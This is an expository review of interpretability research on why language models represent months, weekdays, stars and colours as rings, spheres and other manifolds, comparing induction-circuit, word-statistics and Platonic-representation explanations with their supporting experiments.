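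Words that already have an order keep it when a prompt gives them a new one. When the prompt placed the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the calendar ring stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The calendar order alone could produce a similar pattern, because its second harmonic runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and a shuffled order close to this one would show up in the third and fourth components without any prompt. However, the energy of the new ring fell in those components as the prompt grew, and the model's answers switched from the calendar order to the new one, which suggests that the prompt did have an effect.

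Finally, Park and colleagues replaced the last word's position along the leading components with another word's, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

| Change to the vector | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

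The components clearly influence the prediction, though Park and colleagues call the causal link incomplete.

### Copying as a simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model does not need a map. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. *Previous-token heads* bring in information from the token just before. *Induction heads* find earlier occurrences of the current token and bring in information from the tokens that followed them. Together they form an *induction circuit*, which predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid next word.

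Arditi reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy of about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens, and then switched off selected heads. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell to about 0.40, but the grid remained in the plot. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the grid broke up. With 32 other heads switched off at random, accuracy was about 0.85.

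The grid may therefore be a side effect of previous-token heads. These heads add some of the preceding word's vector to the current one, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes the original vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 entries, and the first two principal components of the resulting vectors formed a grid.

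On a ring of twelve words, we can work out the result exactly, because random vectors with so many entries are almost at right angles to one another. The mixing produces sine and cosine waves, and the wave with k cycles has a variance proportional to

(1 + cos(30k°))²

which is 3.48 for one cycle, 2.25 for two, 1 for three and 0.25 for four. The first circle holds half of the variance. If the mixing is repeated five times, as successive layers might do, it holds 90%. So a grid or ring in a late layer can come from the same kind of mathematics as the circle of months, with neighbours in the prompt in place of neighbours in the training text.

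Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform what they copy, and that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear.

### Averaging layer by layer

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) derived the geometry for a simplified transformer with many layers. They assume that each token attends only to earlier occurrences of a set of words determined by the current word, such as its neighbours on the graph, and that each word in the set receives attention in proportion to how often it has appeared. In their first theorem, they prove that all occurrences of a word then approach a single vector, an average of the vectors of the words in the set. The distance from this limit is at most a constant divided by the square root of the position in the prompt.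 The bound at token 1,400 is half the bound at token 350, which could explain why the grid needs a long prompt.

Each further layer averages the vectors again, and Yang and colleagues prove that the vectors then settle into the smooth patterns that Park and colleagues observed. Yang and colleagues say their framework also explains why the grid is slightly distorted and why its energy never reaches zero.

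The proof assumes the attention pattern and doesn't show that training produces it. Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. But their condition describes heads that resemble induction heads, and Arditi could switch off induction heads without losing the grid. A previous-token head doesn't meet the condition, because it puts all its attention on one neighbour at a time.

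The two accounts also differ on where the averaging happens. Yang and colleagues place it inside the model, so two late occurrences of "math" should have nearly the same vector. In Arditi's account, the model mixes each occurrence with one neighbour, and the average over neighbours appears only when the researcher computes a mean for each word. Arditi's plot of individual vectors favours the second account. When "plane" came before "math", the vector for "math" tended to lie between the means for the two words, and when "egg" came before "math", the vector lay nearer to the mean for "egg".

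### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that inferred structure plays a role alongside copying. They gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring, using the same 16 words. When the two were equally common, both shapes appeared in the vectors, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend.

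However, a blend could show both shapes. Mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs adds the two graphs' tables. If the words' order on the grid is unrelated to their order on the ring, the smooth patterns of one graph are nearly at right angles to those of the other, so the sum can retain both.

They also ran the model on a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended in the same word, and copied the last token's vector from one run to the other. In late layers, this transferred the preference for one graph's neighbours almost completely and raised the scores of links that the receiving prompt had never contained. But the vector came from a prompt generated from the other graph, and the model could have picked up those links by copying from earlier in that prompt. By a late layer, the vector may hold the model's prediction of the next word, however the model arrived at it.

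Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors to new ring prompts is a better test of a general signal. This recovered 45% of the preference for the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore carries some information about which graph the prompt uses. The energy measurements don't support this, because the normalised energy of the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew, and a lower value is supposed to mean a better match.

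In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same rearrangement in three Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2, but the models struggled to use it for other tasks. They continued a walk well when they had to do so immediately, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few tokens later, although the grid was just as clear. In another task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" and had to apply it to a new word. The best results were about 40%, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "largely inert", which agrees with Arditi's view that the grid is a by-product.

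### Calculating a deep layer in advance

These experiments show that a deep layer can arrange words in a ring using the prompt alone, without relying on the words' training statistics. A ring in layer 20 could therefore come from the static vectors, the context, or both. Because the experiments use arbitrary words and artificial prompts, they don't establish what makes the months circular in ordinary text.

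Training a transformer on altered text would separate these possibilities better than another plot. Suppose researchers edited a corpus so that months half a year apart occurred together much more often, and adjusted the months' links to seasonal words to match. If the change is strong enough, the theory of static vectors predicts that the leading circle goes round the year twice. If the deep layers of a transformer trained on this text had the same double circle, pair statistics would be the cause there too. If the deep layers had the ordinary calendar circle instead, the model would have had to learn it from longer patterns in the text.

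The claim that the theory predicts the geometry of deep layers needs a stricter test, with numerical predictions fixed before anyone looks at the model. For example, based on the eigenvalues of the months' table for text8, the circle with two cycles per year should be about 0.66 times as large as the circle with one. Researchers could measure this ratio in every layer of a transformer trained on text8. They would need to use prompts that make clear that "May" is a month, and to report the layers where the prediction fails as well as those where it holds.

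## Which concepts and which frequencies become manifolds

A prediction that someone fixes before looking at a model needs a definite procedure. The theories of word statistics supply one, because they derive shapes from counts that anyone can make. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* comes closest to spelling it out, and its tests on months, chords and stars follow roughly these steps:

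1. Choose a family of words and drop the occurrences in which a word means something else.
2. Give each word a latent coordinate and decide how to measure distance, before looking at any counts.
3. Count how often the words occur near one another and compute M*. For months, Storan and colleagues counted neighbours up to 16 words away and gave the closer ones more weight. For stars, they counted all neighbours within 30 words equally.
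4. Group the pairs of words by distance and, as with Bach's chords, measure the share of the variation in M* that the group averages keep (R²).
5. Calculate the frequencies and radii of the predicted waves from the averages.
6. Compare the prediction with the actual vectors, plane by plane, after rotating each plane to the best fit.
7. Shuffle the words' labels and repeat the comparison.

For the months, the grouping reduces 78 different scores to 7 averages, so even a table of pure noise would give an R² of roughly 0.08. R² with shuffled labels is also worth checking. Shuffling keeps each word's score with itself in the same group, so if these self-scores are unusual, R² will be high for any order of the words.

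The predicted radii should be computed from the averages, not from a smooth curve fitted to them, because the exponential kernel does not fit the months' self-scores. This error changes the radii but not the frequencies. For the kernel that halves with each month, raising the self-scores by 0.5 increases the eigenvalues for one and two cycles from 1.95 and 1 to 2.45 and 1.5. The second circle's radius then rises from 72% to 78% of the first's.

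### How closely real text fits

The months in text8 come close to exact symmetry, with an R² of 0.87 and a cosine of 0.96 between the first four components and the predicted circles. Shuffled labels still average 0.35 because each plane gets its own best rotation, but 95% of the 500 shuffles stayed below 0.53. Storan and colleagues also measured how much of each component belongs to a single frequency, and the four scored 0.99, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.88, compared with about 0.17 for a random direction. A typical step from one month to the next covers 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, compared with 30 and 60 under exact symmetry.

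Karkada and colleagues plotted the average score for each interval between months in Wikipedia, with bars showing the spread between pairs. The exponential kernel passes close to the averages, but they did not report an R², so we can't compare the fit directly with the one for text8. Some pairs of years have negative scores, which a plain exponential cannot produce, so they added a constant to the kernel. Centring the vectors removes the constant, so the predicted shape stays the same.

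Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks in the curve of years to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the two world wars, which link years for reasons other than the interval between them. Because they computed these vectors directly from M*, the kinks must already be in the word counts. The kinks are therefore evidence against exact translation symmetry, but not against word statistics as the source of the curve.

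### Star guides and Wikipedia

The example of stars shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of text. For each of 24 public-domain astronomy books, Storan and colleagues computed the correlation D, across pairs of objects, between the pair's M* score and the cosine of the angle between the two objects in the sky. They kept the four books whose D was higher than at least 95% of the values they got by reassigning the objects to random positions. These four observing guides total 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to use.

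| Text | Mentions of sky objects | D |
|---|---|---|
| *Round the Year with the Stars* | 361 | 0.45 |
| *A Field Book of the Stars* | 345 | 0.34 |
| *Astronomy for Young Australians* | 116 | 0.26 |
| *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* | 364 | 0.22 |
| *Astronomy for Young Folks* (rejected) | 301 | −0.08 |
| text8 | 792 | 0.01 |

The 17 million words of text8 show no trace of the sky's geometry, since about half of the random reassignments did as well (p = 0.48). Although text8 is long, it mentions the objects only about once every 21,000 words, while the four guides mention them about once every 110 words, for a total of 1,186 mentions. Many of the mentions in text8 are not about the sky, because Algol is also a programming language and "peacock" and "mimosa" rarely mean stars.

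*Astronomy for Young Folks* is a fairer comparison because it mentions the objects nearly as often as *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass*. But its monthly chapters keep returning to the same famous objects, while the guides that passed lead the reader from each object to its neighbours. So whether the counts contain the geometry depends on the kind of text.

The amount of text determines how sharp the geometry is. Storan and colleagues simulated counts that followed the guides' kernel exactly, using as many counts as the guides contain. The resulting spheres matched the true positions with cosines mostly between 0.27 and 0.56, and the real guides gave 0.55. The simulation needed 32 to 64 times as many counts to reach 0.92, the cosine for Mistral Large 2.

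The 0.55 figure is somewhat inflated, because the team chose the books by nearly the same property it then measured. The cosine of the angle between two objects is the pattern that the degree-1 harmonics produce. The degree-2 harmonics are a better test, since the selection doesn't directly favour them. They matched with a cosine of 0.39, while shuffled objects averaged 0.27 and stayed below 0.35 in 95% of cases, so the evidence for them is weak but real.

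This makes it hard to predict a large model's geometry. Language models train mostly on general text, and an M* computed from all of it might, like the one for text8, predict no sphere. Yet five of the seven models have a sphere. Storan and colleagues suggest that large models are trained on enough text about stargazing. For this explanation to hold, a model must also distinguish the star Algol from the programming language, as Gemma 2 2B distinguishes the month of May from the verb. The theory of static vectors doesn't separate word senses, so anyone using it to make predictions has to choose which parts of the training text to include.

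### Where the theories predict a poor manifold

The most basic reason a word family fails to form a manifold is that its members have no shared distance. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these families visibly have a symmetry, and they expect many word families to have no symmetry. A tree of categories should give clusters instead of a curve. For a family such as professions, it isn't clear which coordinates to try.

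A word's ambiguity moves its static vector off the manifold. Storan and colleagues' prediction for the months matches with a cosine of 0.90 if every "may" counts as a month, and 0.96 if only those likely to mean the month do.

M* is unreliable for rare words. Suppose the names of two stars would co-occur 0.5 times in a corpus by chance. M* is −2 if they never co-occur, 0.67 if they co-occur once and 1.2 if they co-occur twice, so one sentence can change it from its lowest possible value to a clearly positive one. Storan and colleagues added 0.25 to every star count to reduce this effect, which raises the lowest value in the example to −0.67.

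A shortage of dimensions removes the weakest modes. The season affects thousands of words, so its circle should survive in small vectors, while a concept confined to a few words should disappear first. The ripples of any family should disappear before its main curve. (In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, adding dimensions eventually dissolved the ring.)

Negative eigenvalues affect the fast waves. Writers seldom repeat a month's name within a few words, so suppose we lower each month's score with itself by 0.5 in the halving kernel. The eigenvalues for one to six cycles become 1.45, 0.5, 0.1, −0.07, −0.15 and −0.17. If the months were the whole vocabulary, a model with one vector per word would lose the waves with four or more cycles. A model with separate word and context vectors would keep them, and the wave with six cycles would overtake the one with three. In a real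 vocabulary, the months' own counts are not enough to predict what happens, and we have to split the full M* into its positive and negative parts. Karkada and colleagues did this for Wikipedia and found that both parts have roughly the same symmetry.

A high-frequency wave can also have one of the largest eigenvalues if the kernel has peaks spaced at that wave's period. However, the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number vectors can come from token frequencies alone.

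### Manifolds found by starting from the model

Other researchers start with a model's vectors and look for curved shapes. The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* fits functions of a concept that can be read from the vectors, one at a time, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It found the curve of release dates in Llama-2-7B. Modell applied the probe to 29,503 songs, films and books and to 17,381 places in the United States.

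Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote sentence templates in which one concept varies, such as a person's age, and plotted the principal components of the vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Citing the symmetry theory, they expected concepts that vary continuously to lie on curved surfaces.

| Concept | What the model has | What distance alone predicts | Word counts checked? |
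|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Ring | Ring | No |
| Age, temperature | Smooth curved structure | Open curve | No |
| Colour | Bowl, with hue running around it | Depends on the coordinates | No |
| Release dates | Curve | Open curve | No |
| Places in the US | Curved sheet, with many functions centred on single states | Curved sheet, without state borders | Only for names of states |

Most of these shapes are therefore of the predicted kind. In every layer, the most readable function of the release date is close to the date itself, as expected for the slowest wave on a line. But as the last column shows, nobody in these two studies counted how often the titles, temperatures or colour words occur together, so the agreement is only about the general shape.

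The places are harder to explain. Modell rotated the 32 most readable functions so that each was near zero for most places, and many of them then singled out one state. Rotating 32 smooth waves this way would produce patches about the size of a state even if state borders had no effect. But if the patches follow those borders, distance can't be the reason. Towns in the same state share its name and its news, so a hierarchy of the kind Nava and Wyart studied could add a pattern for each state. This would also fit Barenholtz's finding that the world map in Llama-2-7B mostly records countries.

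The same doubt applies to time. Five rotated functions roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, but five bumps spread over 70 years would each be about 14 years wide even if the model did not represent decades.

Suppose colours fill a flat disc evenly, with hue as the angle. The smoothest patterns on the disc bend it, just as they bend the line of years into a horseshoe. For a disc of radius 1, the two smoothest patterns rise from one side to the other and have wavenumber 1.84. Two saddle-shaped patterns come next, at 3.05, followed at 3.83 by a bowl-shaped pattern that is low in the middle and high at the rim. The first three components should therefore show a saddle. The bowl could still come before the saddle if lightness had its own strong effect on which colour words occur together, and counting colour words in a corpus would show whether it does.

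Both studies also moved vectors along the shapes. Modell added points from the fitted curve to the vectors of 1,400 titles, which made Llama-2-7B more likely to give a release year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the title's decade, and was gone by layer 20. Bhalla and colleagues moved vectors from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of "Thursday", and the output probabilities changed smoothly. In layer 2 of the same model, Gupta and colleagues found stable regions around each day with quick changes between them. The difference may be due to the layer, and moving gradually between two separate clusters can also change probabilities smoothly.

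Both inventories start from concepts that someone chose for being continuous, so they can't reveal a manifold where nobody expected one. Engels and colleagues searched without choosing concepts, by grouping sparse autoencoder directions that point the same way, and found few rings. One reason, according to Bhalla and colleagues, is that an autoencoder can cover a curve with many features, each active on a short stretch, and features for distant stretches need not point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They report that this recovers manifolds they already knew from the templates and finds new ones.

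### Forecasts made before the measurement

None of these studies published its predicted frequencies and radii before comparing them with a model. Karkada and colleagues present two results as new predictions: the Lissajous curves and the rate at which a probe's error falls as components are added. They tested both on the Wikipedia vectors in the same paper.

The harmonics of the sky come closest to a real forecast. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had looked for a sphere and released their activations. The theory implied that these activations should also contain patterns of degree 2 and 3, and Storan and colleagues found them. The theory predicted the number and shapes of these patterns but not their sizes, which depend on a kernel that nobody can measure without the training text. Storan and colleagues also chose the layer after seeing the data, and the prediction failed for gpt-oss-120b.

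The weekdays would make an easy test. Under translation symmetry, their scores reduce to four averages, one for each separation from zero to three days, and these averages determine the sizes of three circles. If the averages follow the exponential kernel, including the average for each day's score with itself, the circle with two cycles per week must be at least 0.55 times as large as the circle with one. Finding a nearly flat ring of weekdays in a model would contradict this prediction.

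## Why different models arrive at the same shapes

Language models that differ in size, design and maker represent the months in a ring, and most of the seven models tested on star names represent them with spherical harmonics. Shared word statistics would explain this agreement. Under the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, it instead comes from the models representing the same reality and growing in scale.

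### The same table gives the same shape

In the simplest case of the word2vec theory, when the vectors have enough dimensions, the Gram matrix of the month vectors equals the submatrix of M* for the months. Two models that reproduce the same M* must therefore arrange the months identically, up to a rotation or reflection.

The toy vectors for 1950, 1960 and 1970 were (−2, 1), (0, −2) and (2, 1). A second model might have (−1, −2), (2, 0) and (−1, 2). These vectors are all different from the first model's, but their inner products are the same because the second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees. The models can also have different numbers of dimensions, since padding the shorter vectors with zeros doesn't change their inner products. A model with too few dimensions to represent all of M* should share the larger model's ring but lack some of its ripples.

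The argument applies to any two models that have learned M*, whatever their architecture. Word2vec approximately learns M*, but nobody has proved that transformers do. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry inside models is "largely governed by task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles", which is a broader claim than their theorems support.

Models can also share a shape without sharing a table. Take two bodies of text in which the association between months depends only on the interval between them, but fades at different rates:

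| | Association halves with each month | Association falls by a fifth with each month |
|---|---|---|
| January's nearest neighbours | December, February | December, February |
| Second circle's radius, relative to the first | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Distance from January to July, relative to January to February | 1.39 | 1.73 |

Both texts give a ring of months in calendar order, but no rotation turns one ring into the other. A shared symmetry is therefore enough for models to agree on which months are neighbours, but they need nearly the same statistics to agree on the distances between months.

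### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. In the paper's analogy to Plato's cave, text and images are shadows of the same world, and increasingly capable models recover the world that casts them.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark also resembled one another more. They then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and caption, they took the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counted the matching pairs across the two lists. The average share of matches is the *mutual nearest-neighbour*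 score. It rose with the quality of the language model, but only to 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different models converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and deep networks tend to learn simple solutions.

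The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives a mathematical argument close to the one about rotations. It assumes a world of discrete events, each of which leaves exactly one distinct record in every kind of data. A model learns to tell records that occur close together in time from random pairs, much as word2vec does. At the optimum, the inner product of two records' embeddings equals their PMI plus a constant. Because records and events correspond one to one, images and text from the same world have the same PMI table. Models trained on either therefore end up with the same Gram matrix, apart from the constant.

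Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real data don't follow the one-to-one rule. An image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption omits most of what is in a picture. They suggested that models trained on two kinds of data can become only as similar as the shared information allows, and found that more detailed captions raised the score.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. On this reading, the hypothesis and the explanation from word statistics differ mainly over how much statistical structure different data share. The paper also argues that measures based on covariance can't establish what a representation is about.

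### Neighbours agree more than distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. A common similarity score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two models' Gram matrices. With many dimensions and few examples, each model's vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the two Gram matrices look alike even if the models have nothing in common. For normally distributed random vectors, the score is about d/(d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 examples, that is about 0.8. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and reporting the best pair raises the score further.

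Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and measuring the scores that arose by chance. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

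You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once, because the local score counted shared neighbours while the global scores depended on numerical similarities. To get a global score that ignores exact distances, they connected all the examples in each model with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on these links remained after the correction and generally grew with the models' ability, as agreement on neighbours did. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, the scores fell and the trend flattened. They had already rescaled the distances in each model, so a difference in overall size doesn't explain this.

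These text and image models are not rotated copies of one another, because a rotation preserves every distance and their distances differ. The results look more like the two rings in the table, which have the same neighbours but different lengths.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether models agree even on neighbours. Among 1,024 examples, there may be only one other car, so both models will pick it as the nearest match to a photograph of a car. Among millions, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. For one vision model and one language model, the score for shared neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 examples and 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between text and images remained stable only when the number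 of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of it. Two models can agree by that measure even if they share only broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 55 language models. The recent models did not continue the original trend when ranked by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but the trend partly continued on the older language benchmarks. The vision models stayed the same, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved.

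Distances between ImageNet photographs in a vision model correlate with distances between long captions in language models. The rank correlation peaked at 0.75 with only the three strongest modes of each model and fell to 0.55 with all modes. Models of the same kind agree on the weaker modes, so those modes are not noise. Text and images therefore seem to share a coarse layout but differ in the detail.

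### Token embeddings of related language models

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the rotation argument's prediction about word vectors. They took the same 20,000 tokens in each of several GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated these similarities between models of the same family. Rotation leaves cosine similarities unchanged, so perfectly rotated copies would have a correlation of 1.

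Most correlations were high, even though the models had different numbers of dimensions. Correlations between Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions were close to 1. Lee and colleagues also wrote each token as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and most tokens had similar weights across models. For some tokens, the weights had nothing in common. The team suggests that these tokens hardly appeared in training, so their vectors are still close to their random starting values. That would fit an explanation based on data, because without data nothing would move a token to the same place in two models.

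There were two exceptions. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations with one another, and Lee and colleagues could not determine why. Three Llama 3 models have separate vectors for reading a token and for predicting it, and only the predicting vectors matched well. The Llama result fits Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory of next-word prediction, which covers only the predicting vectors.

The tests compared models only within the same family, and models in a family share a developer and a way of splitting text into tokens. Lee and colleagues didn't know what data the models were trained on, but assumed that it largely overlapped. Shared data would explain the high correlations, but so might the other things a family has in common.

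Lee and colleagues also used the similarity to transfer *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens and used it to convert steering vectors from one model to the other. Most of the converted vectors had much the same effect as the second model's own. A linear map can stretch as well as rotate, so this is weaker evidence than the correlations that the two models have the same geometry.

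### Where the explanations differ

Both explanations predict that months form a ring in French as well as in English, but they differ over irregularities that come from the language rather than the calendar. In static English vectors, May sits off the ring because "may" is also a verb. In French text without capitals, "mars" means both March and the planet, while "mai" is unambiguous. If word statistics set the shape, March should be the month out of place in static French vectors, though probably by less, since French writers mention the planet far less often than English writers use the verb "may". Under the Platonic hypothesis, such quirks should fade as models improve, as the distortion of "May" does when Gemma 2 2B has enough context.

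In 2013, Mikolov's team mapped English word vectors to Spanish ones with a linear formula (cited by Lee and colleagues). In 2022, Moschella's team joined an encoder trained on one language to a decoder trained on another (cited by Huh and colleagues). These results show that the vectors of different languages have much structure in common, but not whether a ring has the same radii in both languages.

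None of the studies of circles and maps trained otherwise matching models on text from different periods or genres. The closest evidence comes from word counts, without any trained models. The sky's geometry appears in the word counts of observing guides but not in those of the Wikipedia sample text8. If the data explanation is right, a model trained only on text8 should not represent the stars on a sphere, however large the model is. On the Platonic view, a sufficiently capable model should develop the sphere from any text that contains enough information about the stars. But gpt-oss-120b locates stars accurately even though its representations of them form almost no sphere.

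According to the rotation argument, changing the training algorithm makes no difference as long as both versions learn M*. A linear probe can test this because its weights can turn with the vectors, so a rotation doesn't affect its score. Fu and colleagues probed for the last digits of numbers in networks trained on the same text. Probe scores were higher with Muon than with AdamW in Gated DeltaNet (77.8 vs. 69.7) but lower in Mamba-2 (76.7 vs. 80.1), and they stayed at chance in the plain LSTM. These networks can't all hold rotated copies of the same vectors, so at least some of them learned something other than M*.

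A direct factorization of positive PMI scored 27.1, close to word2vec's 29.3. The argument predicts this for methods that factorize closely related tables.

Scale doesn't explain the differences between the networks either. GPT-2 has fewer parameters than Fu and colleagues' own transformer, yet its last digits are easier to read. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that model capacity alone is unlikely to explain why representations agree, because they also depend on the data given to the model. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also held the data source fixed, comparing *world models*, which learn to predict how an environment changes. It reports that models of the same environment developed similar representations, and that a simple mapping between several pairs of good models preserved their ability to plan. The limits of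 this similarity depended on the architecture.

**Images and text.** Word counts can't determine the vectors of a model trained only on images, so shared statistics explain why image and language models agree only if images have similar statistics. Colour is the best example so far. Huh and colleagues built one set of colour vectors from the colours that occur together in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and took another from language models. Both resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. The evidence is a visual comparison for one concept, but it shows how two kinds of data can lead to the same shape.

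The seasonal model of Karkada and colleagues suggests why different models might arrive at the same shapes. The time of year affects which words appear together in text and which things appear together in photographs, such as snow and bare trees. If both sets of associations depend only on the interval between seasons and fade as it grows, a text model and an image model would both represent the seasons as a ring, but with different radii. Nobody has tested this for seasons. For colour, researchers could measure how the strength of association changes with the distance between colours in text and in images, predict the radii from each, and check whether the radii in the two kinds of model differ by the predicted amount.
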